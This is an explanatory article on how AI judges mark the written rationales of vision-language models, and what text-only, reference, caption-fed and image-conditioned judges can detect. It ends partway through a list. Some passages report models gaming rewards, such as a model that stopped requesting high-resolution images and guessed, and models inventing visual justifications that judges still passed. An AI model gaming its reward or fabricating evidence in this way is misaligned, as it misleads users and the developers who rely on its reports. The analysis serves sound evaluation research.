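# Do judges of multimodal reasoning need to see the image?

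## What does a rationale judge do, and what can it be shown?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. People ask such models about photographs, charts, scanned forms, medical images and geometry diagrams. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) describes the usual design. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of numerical vectors, called visual tokens. An adapter converts them into a form a language model can use, and the language model receives them along with the question and writes an answer.

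Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is called a rationale here and a chain of thought in much of the literature. A judge is another model that scores, accepts or ranks what the first model wrote. A bare answer such as "15" hardly needs a judge, since a short program can compare it with an answer key. A rationale is harder to mark because two good ones may have almost no wording in common, and having people read thousands of them is slow and expensive.

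A judge need not receive everything that the first model received, and many judges never receive the image. How much this matters depends on where a rationale goes wrong.

### A bar chart and four rationales

Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in 2021 and 55 in 2022, and the question is how much sales rose. The right answer is 15. Here are four rationales a model might write.

| Rationale | Values given for the bars | Calculation | Answer | Fault |
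|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 and 55 | 55 − 40 = 15 | 15 | None |
| B | 45 and 60 | 60 − 45 = 15 | 15 | Both readings are false |
| C | 40 and 55 | 55 − 40 = 20 | 20 | The subtraction is false |
| D | None ("the chart clearly shows a rise of 15") | None | 15 | Nothing supports the answer |

In B, the model reads each bar as 5 too high, but the errors cancel in the subtraction. If the question asked for the percentage rise instead, the misreading would give 33.3% (15 on a base of 45) rather than the correct 37.5% (15 on the true base of 40). In C, the readings match the chart but the subtraction is wrong, so a judge can find the mistake without seeing the image.

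D is hard to judge because everything it says is true. Sales did rise by 15. But the model gives no bar values and shows no arithmetic, and the word "clearly" makes the answer sound more confident without adding evidence. A reader can therefore check only the conclusion, and a model that guessed could have written the same words.

B and C are simplified, but real models produce both patterns. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) shows examples from ThinkLite-VL, a vision-language model trained to reason at length. In some, the model misdescribes the image but still reaches a correct answer. In another, it describes the image accurately, then reasons incorrectly and gets the answer wrong.

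They also point out that a model may arrive at its answer through a statistical shortcut and write the rationale afterwards as a justification. This limits what any judge can establish by scoring the text. A judge can perhaps confirm that the readings in A match the chart, but not that the model got 15 by subtracting them.

### Perception steps and inference steps

B describes the image incorrectly, while C draws a wrong conclusion from its description of the image. A perception step states what the image shows, for example "the 2022 bar stands at 55". An inference step draws a conclusion from earlier steps, using arithmetic, logic or general knowledge.

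Uppaal and colleagues divide rationales similarly. They check only perception steps for visual faithfulness, since inference steps make no direct claim about the image. The benchmark *MM-CoT* (2025) uses a similar split between "what is seen" and "what follows". Its task is to pick the one sound chain of reasoning from several. Some of the wrong chains include things that are absent from the image or contradicted by it, and others have faulty logic.

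Perception claims and inferences are not always easy to separate. "Sales rose by 15" is an inference if the model has just subtracted 40 from 55, but D presents the same claim as something visible in the chart. Geometry problems often mix the two. In one example from *RelPRM* (Gui, Chen and Zhang, 2026), the choice between sine and cosine depends on whether a side of a triangle is adjacent to the marked angle or opposite it, which only the diagram shows. If a model identifies the side as adjacent or opposite and computes its length in the same sentence, that sentence contains both a perception claim and an inference, and one can be right while the other is wrong.

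A model can also make a bad inference without an arithmetic error. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) uses pictures too ambiguous to support a confident answer. In one case, a model correctly describes some unlabeled capsules, then declares the scene safe and treats them as vitamins. The model's mistake is deciding that the description was enough to go on. *HumblePRM* treats this decision as a separate stage called calibration.

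### What the verdicts are for

The most familiar use of a judge is to score a benchmark. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models 522 questions about images and video clips, and the models answered in their own words. A judge, Claude Opus 5, then checked each reply against one or more written criteria. A reply counted as correct only if it met all of them. The judge marks answers, so a model could pass with a poor rationale or none.

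Judges also choose among a model's outputs. A developer can have a model answer the same question many times and keep the most common answer, but this fails when the right answer is rare. Voting also ignores the reasoning, so a vote over the four rationales above returns 15 without distinguishing between A, B and D. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) adds a trained judge that takes the image, the question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. Ranking the samples by the judge's score can put a correct answer first even when few samples contain it.

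The same score can serve as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many outputs, a scorer rates them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of vision-language models from Alibaba, describes a training setup that combines two sources of reward. Fixed rules score tasks with a checkable answer. For more open-ended tasks, a judge model compares each response with a reference answer. The judge is either Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which accepts images, or Qwen3, which handles only text.

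A judge's mistakes probably matter most in training, where a wrong verdict changes the model rather than just distorting a benchmark score. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) raises this worry about judges that miss errors. If the reward depends on the final answer alone, A, B and D all get the same reward, and nothing in training favours the rationale that got the bars right.

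### Four things a judge might receive

A judge receives at least the question and the rationale. Sammani and colleagues have such a judge work out the answer from the rationale, without the image, the correct answer or outside knowledge. If it arrives at an answer, the rationale held enough information to support one. This tests whether the rationale is complete, but not whether it is true.

A text-only judge can also receive a reference, and references vary widely in content. For the bar chart, the reference might be only the answer, "15", without the bar values. It could instead be a worked solution that gives 40, 55 and the subtraction, or a rubric listing what a good response must mention.

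Guo and colleagues give their judge the question, a reference answer, a rubric and the model's reply, and by default they withhold the image or video. They did not want the judge to reinterpret what people had already examined, so they wrote rubrics that it could check against the reference answer. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) applies the same idea to individual steps. Its judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, receives a step-by-step solution written by a person, matches the sentences of the rationale to the steps of that solution, and marks each step correct or incorrect.

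A caption-fed judge receives a written description in place of the image. Much depends on who wrote the description and what they chose to include. "A bar chart with sales of 40 in 2021 and 55 in 2022" and "a bar chart showing growth in sales" are both accurate captions of the example, but only the first contains the numbers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) uses captions to study models that answer questions about blank or unrelated images. A vision-language model captions each image that the answering model received, and the judge, GPT-5.5, compares the response with that caption. This makes the judge caption-fed, although the paper calls it "image-aware".

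An image-conditioned judge receives the image along with the question and the rationale, so it has the evidence needed to tell whether a value is 40 or 45. However, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) find in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that such judges often make little use of the image.

These conditions can overlap. A reference-based judge scores against a supplied answer, solution or rubric, while a reference-free judge works without one, and either can be used with or without an image. Khan and colleagues test reference-guided judges on questions about images, giving them both the image and a model answer. Uppaal and colleagues supply no reference, but they have their image-conditioned judge write a detailed description of the image before it labels any step, so it works from both the image and its own caption.

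Researchers have been comparing these conditions since the early work on such judges. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, ran judges with the image, with no visual input, and with a detailed description written by GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, which in this setting means much the same as vision-language model.)

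### Scoring one output, comparing two, and scoring each step

In the simplest format, the judge scores a single output. Chen and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5. Khan and colleagues try several versions of the instructions, some with a grading rubric and some with separate scores for different aspects of quality.

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two outputs for the same question and picks the better one. Chen and colleagues also allow a tie. The order of presentation can sway the result, so Khan and colleagues run every comparison twice, swapping the positions the second time. Pairs can isolate one kind of error. For example, A and B differ only in their numbers for the bars, and A and D differ in whether the model shows any work. Chen and colleagues also test batch ranking, which extends the comparison to a whole set of responses that the judge ranks from best to worst, with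 no ties.

Step-by-step scoring marks the parts of a rationale separately. A model trained to do this is a process reward model. In the version that Gui and colleagues describe, it receives the image *I*, the question *q*, the earlier steps *s*₁ to *s*ᵢ₋₁ and the current step *s*ᵢ, and returns an estimate of the probability that the current step is correct:

P(*s*ᵢ is correct | *I*, *q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ)

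The judge does not receive the later steps. Developers use the step scores to find where a rationale fails or to rank candidate solutions. To rank solutions, they must first combine each solution's step scores into one number, such as the average or the lowest score.

A process reward model is usually contrasted with an outcome reward model, which gives one score for the result. Reddy and colleagues train one of each from the same small vision-language model on the same rationales, changing only where the labels go. The process reward model gets a correct-or-incorrect label at the end of every step, while the outcome reward model gets one only at the end of the last step. With a single label at the end, the training signal doesn't distinguish a model that misread the image from one that described it correctly and then drew an unwarranted conclusion.

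Step labels need a convention for calculations that follow an error. In B, the model subtracts correctly (60 − 45 = 15), but both numbers are wrong. Gui and colleagues check a calculation against the values the rationale has already stated, so a valid operation can count as correct even after a false premise, and they check the final answer separately. Under their rule, the two readings and the subtraction in B would be labelled wrong, wrong, right. A stricter rule marks everything after the first error as wrong, which gives wrong, wrong, wrong. C is labelled right, right, wrong under both rules. Two datasets could therefore label the same step differently even if they agree about the chart and the arithmetic.

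### Judging the judge

Whatever the format, researchers usually check a judge's verdicts against human opinion. Chen and colleagues measure how closely a judge's scores track human scores, how often it picks the same winner of a pair, and how far its rankings differ from human rankings. Zou and colleagues define a judge's accuracy as the share of pairs in which it chooses the response that people preferred. But people prefer one response to another for many reasons, so agreement with them does not show whether the judge checked anything against the image.

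Khan and colleagues use a more controlled method. They introduce a specific error into a good answer, for instance changing a dalmatian on the grass to a labrador, and people confirm that each altered answer deserves a lower mark. Then they test whether the judge detects the error. The bar chart answers can be altered in the same way. Changing both readings in A by the same amount and carrying the change through the subtraction gives B, which has a perception error but the same final answer. Changing only the result of the subtraction gives C.

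## What can a judge decide from text alone, and what does a reference answer add?

Suppose someone asks how much sales rose, first about a chart with bars at 40 and 55, then about one with bars at 45 and 60. Rationale A reads the bars as 40 and 55, which is correct only for the first chart, while rationale B reads them as 45 and 60, which is correct only for the second. A text-only judge with no reference receives the same text for a given rationale whichever chart is used, so it must give each rationale the same score for both charts.

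A more capable judge has the same problem. Its score depends on the question *q* and the rationale *r*, and the image is not among its inputs. A stronger language model may check sums more reliably or know more about the world, but it cannot respond to a difference that appears only in the image. (Some judges sample their verdicts and vary from run to run. For them, the odds of each verdict must be the same for both charts.)

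### How well can a judge guess?

A judge can still do better than a coin toss, because some claims are likelier than others. Let *p* be the probability that a visual claim is true, given *q*, *r* and the judge's general knowledge. If the judge accepts the claim, it is right with probability *p*. If it rejects the claim, it is right with probability 1 − *p*. A judge that accepts such claims with probability *a* is therefore right with probability

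*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

This is linear in *a*, so it is highest at either *a* = 0 or *a* = 1. The best possible accuracy on the claim is therefore max(*p*, 1 − *p*), which the judge reaches by always accepting when *p* is above one half and always rejecting when *p* is below.

Take 1,000 perception steps, each with *p* = 0.7, so that about 700 are true and 300 are false. With nothing in the text to separate them, a judge can expect these results:

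| Policy | Accuracy | False steps rejected | True steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 70% | 0 of 300 | 0 of 700 |
| Reject 30% at random | 58% | 90 of 300 | 210 of 700 |
| Reject everything | 30% | 300 of 300 | 700 of 700 |

The most accurate policy detects no errors. The other two detect some, but they reject true steps at the same rate. A judge that checks nothing can therefore reach 70% accuracy, so a fair test also has to count the errors the judge catches.

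In practice *p* differs from claim to claim. Suppose half of the 1,000 steps have *p* = 0.95 and the other half have *p* = 0.45, which still averages 0.7. The best judge accepts the first half and rejects the second. Its accuracy rises only to 75%, but it now rejects 275 of the 300 false steps. It also rejects 225 true steps because they sounded unlikely, and accepts the 25 false steps in the first half because their wording doesn't distinguish them from the 475 true ones.

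Text helps a judge to the extent that false claims sound less likely than true ones, but misreadings of an image often sound just as likely. If a model reads a bar at 40 as 45, its sentence is as believable as the correct one. Comparing two rationales helps a little more. If the two give different values for the same bar, the judge can tell that at least one misreads the chart, but not which.

### What the text gives away

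A text-only judge can catch some errors, such as the false subtraction in rationale C. It can tell that 20 doesn't follow from 40 and 55, but not whether the bars really stand at those values. It can also catch contradictions. If a model puts the 2022 bar at 55 in one sentence and at 50 in another, at least one reading is wrong, though the judge can't tell which from the text. Pie chart slices that add up to 130% also point to a misreading.

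A judge can also use general knowledge to doubt a claim. In an example from *Routing by Reasoning Need* (2026), a vision-language model that writes by refining a draft over many steps had to pick the hottest months from a line graph of temperatures in Adelaide. It wrote that the graph peaks in June, July and August, and chose those months. A judge that knows Adelaide is in Australia could doubt this without the graph, because those are winter months there. General knowledge wouldn't help it check a claim about the sales of an unnamed company. And when an image shows something unusual, a judge that relies on general knowledge will tend to reject a true description.

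A text-only judge can also mark D down for not showing its values and working, if its instructions ask for support. But this puts B ahead of D, even though D is true and B's readings are false, because B gives two values and subtracts them correctly.

The share of errors that leave traces in the text depends heavily on the task. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers to their questions about images and clips. Only 5% of the failures came from drawing a wrong conclusion from correct facts, while 53% came from misreading what the scene shows and 41% from missing or misreading something it only implies. Claude Opus 5 assigned these labels by comparing each answer with a reference, so the exact shares are uncertain. The questions deliberately exclude calculation and specialist knowledge, which keeps reasoning errors rare. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark*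 analyzes 282 responses from OpenAI's o1, and faulty reasoning accounts for about a third of the errors.

A judge may be unable to detect an error from the text alone, as one failure from Guo and colleagues' set shows. The question was whether the chains between some horses and a plough were bearing its weight. GPT-6 Astra answered that the chains hang slack, in drooping curves, and so bear no load. The inference is sound, but according to the human reference answer, the chains are taut and straight. To find the error, a judge would need the image or something written by a person who had examined it.

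### What a reference settles

With a reference *g*, the judge needs the probability that a claim is true given *q*, *r* and *g*. If the reference gives the 2021 bar as 40, the probability that it is 45 falls almost to zero, and the judge can confidently reject that reading. If the reference contains nothing that bears on the claim, *p* doesn't change and the judge still has to guess.

A reference can also narrow things down without settling them. The bare answer "15" fixes the difference between the bars but not their heights. It rules out a rationale with readings of 40 and 60, and leaves 40 and 55 on the same footing as 45 and 60. This is how the four rationales fare under each condition:

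| Rationale | No reference | Reference answer "15" | Worked solution (40, 55, 55 − 40 = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No fault visible | Answer matches | Every step matches |
| B | No fault visible | Answer matches | Both readings contradict the solution |
| C | Subtraction is false | Subtraction is false and answer is wrong | Subtraction is false, but both readings match |
| D | No values or working | Answer matches, still no working | Answer matches, but both readings are missing |

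B is the important row. A text-only judge can catch its misreadings if the reference contains the right values, and otherwise it can't.

In the Adelaide question, the judge in *Routing by Reasoning Need* used a reference to settle a perception step without seeing the image. The judge received a written explanation that puts January and February highest, just above 20 °C, and rejected the claim of a midyear peak because the claim contradicted that explanation. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate an improvement over a baseline, and they caution that such scores do not prove a rationale faithful.

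In the same example, the reference answer also seems to have lowered a score that should have depended on coherence alone. The judge gave the rationale the lowest mark for factual support, which is reasonable, but also the lowest mark for answer support, which concerns only whether the rationale leads coherently to the model's own answer. The rationale did, since the model described a peak in June, July and August and then chose those months.

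### Checking only the final answer

The smallest useful reference is the correct answer alone. *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such answers to train a vision-language model by reinforcement learning. The model starts with a low-resolution copy of the image and can request the full-resolution version. A language model judges each response by comparing the vision-language model's answer with the correct one, given the question, and returns 1 if they match in meaning and 0 if they don't.

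A simple program would be cheaper to run than a language model, but programs handle open-ended answers badly, and even numbers can cause trouble. Yang and colleagues describe a chart question whose correct answer, 47 percent, was stored as 47. The usual scoring code rejected "47%" and "0.47" because it converted percentages to fractions before comparing them with 47. It also accepted the wrong answer 46 because it allowed errors of up to 5%. A language model can treat 47 and 47% as the same answer here.

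Yang and colleagues withheld the image from the judge to keep biases from the visual content and the weaknesses of vision-language models out of the reward. They report that language models judged more accurately and hallucinated less than vision-language models. Leaving the image out also saves computation. A photo of 2048 × 1024 pixels takes up 2,678 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, and the judge has to assess 16 responses to every question in their training.

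A user study of 1,000 cases found no misclassifications by the judge. If those cases were a random sample, the judge's true error rate is probably below about 0.3%, since a judge with that error rate would make no mistakes in 1,000 cases only about one time in 20. This is good evidence that a language model can match answers, but not that it can assess rationales, because the judge's instructions concern only the predicted answer.

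In the version that Yang and colleagues trained on 130,000 question-and-answer pairs, the reward is 1 point for a correct answer, plus 0.5 points for any response that puts its reasoning and its answer between the required markers. The content of the reasoning does not affect the reward. If all four responses were formatted correctly, A, B and D would each receive 1.5 points and C would receive 0.5.

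An earlier problem in the same project shows how a reward like this can favour guesses. To save computation, Yang and colleagues first subtracted 0.1 points from correct answers that relied on the high-resolution image. The model soon stopped requesting that image. They argue that a model can sometimes guess the right answer from a blurry image, and that the judge gives a lucky guess the same mark as a careful reading. To fix this, they counted correct answers across all the responses to a question, which gave them information that no single verdict contained. If low-resolution attempts supplied less than 20% of the correct answers, they penalised answering without the sharper image. Otherwise, they penalised requesting it.

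Answer checking did improve the answers. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B at full resolution with this judge raised its score from 61.6 to 67.5 on MMVet, a test of mixed visual skills, and from 68.2 to 71.2 on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. Its score stayed at 68.6 on RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding of everyday scenes. These scores don't show whether the model's written readings of the images became more accurate.

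The method also needs questions with one right answer. Yang and colleagues removed tasks such as image description and essay writing from their training data, because many different responses could be correct.

### Rubrics from people who have seen the image

A rubric can include more than the answer. Guo and colleagues' benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning has 522 questions and 723 criteria, which the judge uses to check replies without seeing the image. The judge is instructed to treat the reference as correct whenever the model disagrees with it, and to give no credit for hedges or near misses.

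Claude Opus 5, which grades the answers, gets only 30.5% of the questions right itself, which is a good reason not to have it grade from its own reading of the image. With a human reference, it can grade questions that it could not have answered. Using a different model as the judge might not help, because models tend to make the same mistakes. On the questions that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. A judge relying on its own reading of the image would therefore probably often make the same error as the model it was grading.

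The verdicts are also consistent across judges. Guo and colleagues had three judges from different companies grade the answers of five models, and all three gave the same verdict on 95.2% of the items. They ranked the five models in the same order, although GPT-5.6 Terra was about 2.4 points stricter than the other two. This agreement shows that the criteria are clear enough for different judges to apply in the same way. It can't reveal a mistake in the reference answer, because all three judges used the same one and were told to trust it.

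This design reduces the work of judging but adds the work of writing and checking references. Every question had to pass three rounds of independent review, and only 522 of the 3,466 that people wrote were kept. The work is worthwhile for a benchmark because many models will be tested on the same questions, but nobody can do it for each new photograph that a user uploads.

The criteria determine how much of a rationale this design checks. In one video, a woman takes objects from other workers, examines them and hands them back. The question is why she takes them. GPT-6 Astra, which had tools for cropping and enlarging frames, correctly described her as an inspector but didn't mention that she returned the objects. Its answer met only half of the criteria and failed. A rubric like this one can require evidence as well as a conclusion. For the bar chart, B and D would both fail if the criteria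 required the values 40 and 55.

But 71.5% of the questions have a single criterion, so a model can pass them by luck. To test this, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the questions without the images and clips, and its score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. The model passed only four questions on all three attempts, so guessing is a small problem on this benchmark overall. Some guesses still passed. When asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director, the model said the director was too far away. The reference answer was also no, so the judge passed the response even though the model had made up its visual justification.

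In another case, the question mentioned rescue workers clearing a muddy channel, and asked what had formed it and what visible evidence supported the answer. The model suggested a flash flood or a flow of mud and debris, and cited exposed roots and uprooted trees. These invented details happened to match the scene, so a judge that saw the image would have had no advantage over one that saw only the text.

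### Matching steps to a worked solution

With a worked solution, a judge can go through a rationale step by step, as Qwen3-32B does in *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark*. A step of the solution has a match if a sentence in the rationale makes the same point and performs the same kind of operation, such as gathering information from an image or doing arithmetic. If a reference solution *R* has *k* steps, the score is

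score(*R*) = (number of steps in *R* with a match in the rationale) / *k*

Many questions have more than one reference solution, and the rationale keeps its best score across them.

Suppose the bar chart solution has three steps: 2021 is 40, 2022 is 55, and 55 − 40 = 15. A matches all three and scores 100%. C matches the two readings and scores 67%. B matches neither reading, and its subtraction earns credit only if the judge treats 60 − 45 as the same step as 55 − 40. So the method can separate A from B without an image, while answer checking cannot.

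The paper calls this score precision, but it measures what information retrieval calls recall, the share of the reference that the rationale recovers. Precision would be the share of the rationale's own claims that are correct. Unlike precision, this score doesn't fall when a model adds a false claim. If A also included the sentence "the 2020 bar stands at 70" and the chart had no such bar, A would still score 100%, because it would still match every step in the reference.

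Alternative routes to the answer cause the opposite problem. If the chart had "+15" printed between the bars, reading the label would be a valid way to answer, but it would match almost nothing in a solution based on subtraction. The benchmark reduces this risk by providing an average of 1.93 solutions per question. It can't remove the risk entirely, because the judge can only credit routes that someone has already thought of.

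The results suggest that these scores depend on more than the quality of the reasoning. Grok 3, in its reasoning mode, recovered 84.41% of the reference steps but gave the right final answer only 47.16% of the time. One likely reason is that many reference solutions begin by restating the task, a step that almost any coherent response will match. Some of Grok's final answers may also have been in a form that the program extracting them could not read. Qwen2-VL-7B got 54.50% of its answers right but had a step score of only 5.77%. The paper attributes such low scores largely to small models ignoring the instruction to write out their reasoning, so a low score can mean that steps were missing rather than wrong.

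References also contain mistakes. GPT-4o drafted the solutions from the images, the question and the correct answer, and 17 people then checked them. They corrected at least one reasoning step in 1,198 of the 4,750 samples, about a quarter. They also found 355 wrong final answers, about 7.5%, in the source datasets. Without those corrections, a judge following the reference would have marked right answers as wrong. The checking took about 200 working hours. If that is the total for all 17 people, they spent roughly two and a half minutes on each sample. Samples averaged six images and more than 14 reasoning steps, so some errors probably remain.

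### Claims the reference leaves out

A long rationale usually describes more of an image than the reference does. The reference doesn't help a text-only judge check the extra claims, so the judge can either accept each one and risk passing something false, or reject it and risk penalising something true.

Judges differ in how they treat claims that the reference doesn't cover. Guo and colleagues tell their judge that extra incorrect detail matters only if it contradicts a criterion, and step matching ignores extra claims altogether. *Routing by Reasoning Need* is stricter and reserves high marks for rationales that introduce no unsupported facts. Under the lenient approaches, a model can add false details to a good answer without losing marks, so using the scores as a training reward would not discourage invented detail. The strict approach can take marks away for mentioning something real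 that the reference omits, so training on its scores would encourage models to write less about the image.

The name of a score can hide this choice. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) covers material whose harm may depend on how an image and its text combine. Its rubric includes a 0–3 mark for "visual grounding", which measures whether the reasoning identifies the same key visual evidence as a written ground-truth explanation. This is a sensible way to check whether a model noticed what mattered, but a correct observation about another part of the image would not raise the mark.

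### Is the rationale enough to work out the answer?

Sammani and colleagues use a text-only judge to test whether a rationale is sufficient, which doesn't require the image. The judge works out the answer from the rationale alone, and they compare its answer with the correct one.

On the bar chart, A, B and D all lead the judge to 15. C leads to 20 if the judge copies its conclusion and to 15 if the judge redoes the subtraction. B passes even though both of its readings are false. The rationale "the 2022 bar is taller than the 2021 bar" is true but would fail, because nobody could get a number from it.

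The test is useful for finding missing steps. Sammani and colleagues ran it on 300 random questions from each benchmark. In most cases the judge, working from the rationale, was about as accurate as the model that had seen the image. The clearest exceptions were on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, where the judge did worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Those models apparently got some answers right using steps they never wrote down. The rationales were cut off at 300 tokens, though, so some of the missing steps may have come later. The gap between the judge's accuracy and the model's was generally smaller for larger and newer models.

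They also ran a finer version on HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions that tests for hallucination. Here the judge does receive the correct answer and marks whether each sentence supports "yes", "no" or neither. Uncertain sentences tended to come early. In about 75% of cases, support for the correct answer appeared around the middle of the rationale. The instructions tell the judge not to assess factual correctness, so a false sentence about the image can count as support.

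To check the judge against people, Sammani and colleagues gave five annotators 50 items each. The annotators worked under the same conditions, with the question and the rationale but no image. These are the rates at which the different answers agreed:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judge and vision-language model | 94.3% |
| Person and vision-language model | 86.2% |
| Person and judge | 83.3% |
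| Judge and correct answer | 76.4% |
| Vision-language model and correct answer | 75.9% |
| Person and correct answer | 69.5% |

Sammani and colleagues take the 83.3% agreement between people and the judge as support for replacing people with the judge. That seems fair for measuring sufficiency, but only one person answered each item, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

The same figures show that when the model is wrong, the judge usually follows its rationale to the same wrong answer. The vision-language model was wrong on 24.1% of the items, and the judge gave a different answer from the model on only 5.7%. Even if all those disagreements fell on items the model got wrong, the judge must have repeated the model's wrong answer on at least 18.4% of all items, or about three-quarters of the model's errors. Sammani and colleagues can identify these cases because they compare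 the judge's answers with the correct ones afterwards. A rationale like B would also pass that comparison, because its answer is right.

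## How well does a caption stand in for the image?

Nobody can write a reference for every photograph users upload, but a vision-language model can caption each one. A judge then checks the rationale against the caption instead of the image. The judge can be any language model, including one that can't take images, and the same caption can be used for every rationale about an image.

But the judge can't tell apart two images with the same caption. The caption "A bar chart of annual sales" fits both the chart with bars at 40 and 55 and the chart with bars at 45 and 60, so it doesn't help the judge choose between rationales A and B.

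### Which captions separate A from B

Here are seven captions that a model might write for the chart with bars at 40 and 55. The last one contains a misreading.

| Caption | Rationale A (40 and 55) | Rationale B (45 and 60) | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A bar chart of annual sales" | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | No |
| "A bar chart showing growth in sales" | Fits | Fits | No |
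| "A bar chart showing that sales rose by 15" | Fits | Fits | No |
| "Sales of about 40 in 2021 and about 55 in 2022" | Fits | Doubtful | Only if the judge reads "about" strictly |
| "The 2021 bar stands at 40" | First reading matches | First reading is contradicted | Yes |
| "Sales of 40 in 2021 and 55 in 2022" | Both readings match | Both readings are contradicted | Yes |
| "Sales of 45 in 2021 and 60 in 2022" | Both readings are contradicted | Both readings match | Yes, but in favour of B |

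A caption's content matters more than its length. The fifth caption has only six words but is enough to show the error in B, while a paragraph about the chart's title, colours and gridlines would not be.

A caption can omit details the judge needs because the captioner usually writes it before anyone knows what the rationale will claim. Giving the captioner the question helps. If the question is about the rise in sales, the captioner will probably read the two bars. But a rationale can also mention things the question didn't call for, such as a third bar or a footnote. Captions can also easily leave out positions. "A right triangle with one marked angle and two labelled sides" is accurate, but it doesn't specify which labelled side is adjacent to the angle.

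Captioners also make mistakes. Suppose the captioner and the model that wrote the rationale each misread one chart in ten, and their errors are independent. Only the rationale will be wrong on 9% of charts, and only the caption on another 9%. A judge that always trusts the caption will then reject about as many correct readings as incorrect ones.

A caption exposes fewer of the first model's errors if the captioner tends to make the same ones. If the captioner misreads the same charts in the same way, its captions will confirm every false reading. A similar problem arises when the judge writes its own caption. Even if it can also see the image, a judge that misread a bar while captioning may misread it again while judging.

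### Answering questions from captions

*CaptionQA* (2025), a benchmark from researchers at AMD and Stanford University, measures how much useful information captions keep. A vision-language model captions each image, and a language model then answers multiple-choice questions from the caption alone. The 33,027 questions, an average of 50.3 per image, all require visual information. The images cover natural scenes, documents, online shopping and robotics-style tasks. Asking so many questions about each image tests for details that a captioner could not have known would matter. Among models with nearly identical scores on ordinary image question-answering benchmarks, caption usefulness was lower by up to 32%. A model can therefore be good at finding details when asked about them but still leave them out of its captions.

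Captions do better in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025). Qwen2.5-VL models of four sizes captioned the images in ViRL39K, a dataset of visual reasoning questions, and a small text-only reasoning model answered from the captions. The reasoning model answered more than 75% of the questions correctly when the captions came from the two largest captioners, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The paper still advises against replacing images with captions when training a vision-language model, because training on text alone can't improve the part of the model that processes images.

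These results concern answering questions, which requires less of a caption than marking a rationale does. With the caption "a bar chart showing that sales rose by 15", a language model would answer the bar chart question correctly every time, but the same caption doesn't help a judge tell A from B. A model can answer a question if the caption includes whatever leads to the answer, but to mark a rationale it needs something that bears on each claim, including the false ones, and nobody can list those in advance.

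### An early test with descriptions and without them

Chen and colleagues ran the first well-known comparison of judges given a description of the image and judges given no visual information. They used five models that are now several generations old. GPT-4V and Gemini can take images but didn't receive any in this test, and the other three handle only text. The table gives the correlation between each judge's scores and human scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. It also gives the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the judge picked the response that people preferred.

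| Judge | Correlation, no visual information | Correlation, with description | Pairwise accuracy, no visual information | Pairwise accuracy, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.299 | 0.435 | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Gemini | 0.108 | 0.120 | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.223 | 0.154 | 64.4% | 59.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 0.151 | 0.054 | 73.1% | 54.3% |
| LLaMA2-70b | 0.126 | 0.060 | 53.7% | 55.0% |

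For all three text-only models, the correlation fell when they received a description, and Mixtral's pairwise accuracy dropped by almost 19 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models judge much better with descriptions, but the correlation they cite, 0.435, is GPT-4V's. The long descriptions may have distracted the weaker text-only models from the responses, but that is only a guess.

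The paper is also inconsistent about which models wrote the descriptions. It lists GPT-4V in the methods section but the three text-only models in the results section. Those three can't see images, so GPT-4V almost certainly wrote the descriptions and the text-only models served only as judges.

The description seems to have helped GPT-4V with scoring. Each condition covered about 600 scores, so the gain in correlation is probably too large to be noise. The gain in pairwise accuracy is only one percentage point, or about four pairs in 425, and the two conditions didn't cover the same pairs. GPT-4V returned a verdict on all 425 when it had descriptions, but on only 355 when it had none. Chen and colleagues skipped items on which the judge twice failed to give a usable reply, and the skipped pairs may have been harder than the rest.

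A judge may also need the description less when comparing two responses. It can see which is more complete and better explained, and people often prefer that one. A judge scoring a single response out of 5 has nothing to compare it with, so a description has more to add.

Chen and colleagues go further and report that judges with descriptions did better on pairs than the standard judges with images. GPT-4V's accuracy was 87.8% with descriptions, compared with 77.3% with images across all 14 source datasets, or 80.6% across the ten they started with. But the image-based figures come from the full data, with more than 8,000 pairs, while the runs without images used a 10% sample. The judge with no visual information also beat the image-based figures, with 86.8%, so the descriptions can't explain the difference. The sample may have contained easier pairs. The correlations with images, 0.490 across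 the 14 datasets and 0.557 across the ten, can't be fairly compared with the 0.435 obtained without images either. To measure how much is lost when a caption replaces the image, the same judge would have to mark the same responses both ways.

### The same judge with captions and with images

Ahmed and colleagues ran that comparison on the much coarser task of spotting answers to questions about blank or unrelated images. They call an answer a mirage if the model responds as though the image supported the question. In one example, a model is given a blank image and asked where the colon is most prominent, and it replies that the colon appears most prominent in the upper right quadrant.

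Their caption-fed judge, GPT-5.5, answers four yes-or-no questions about each response:

- Does the response give a substantive answer?
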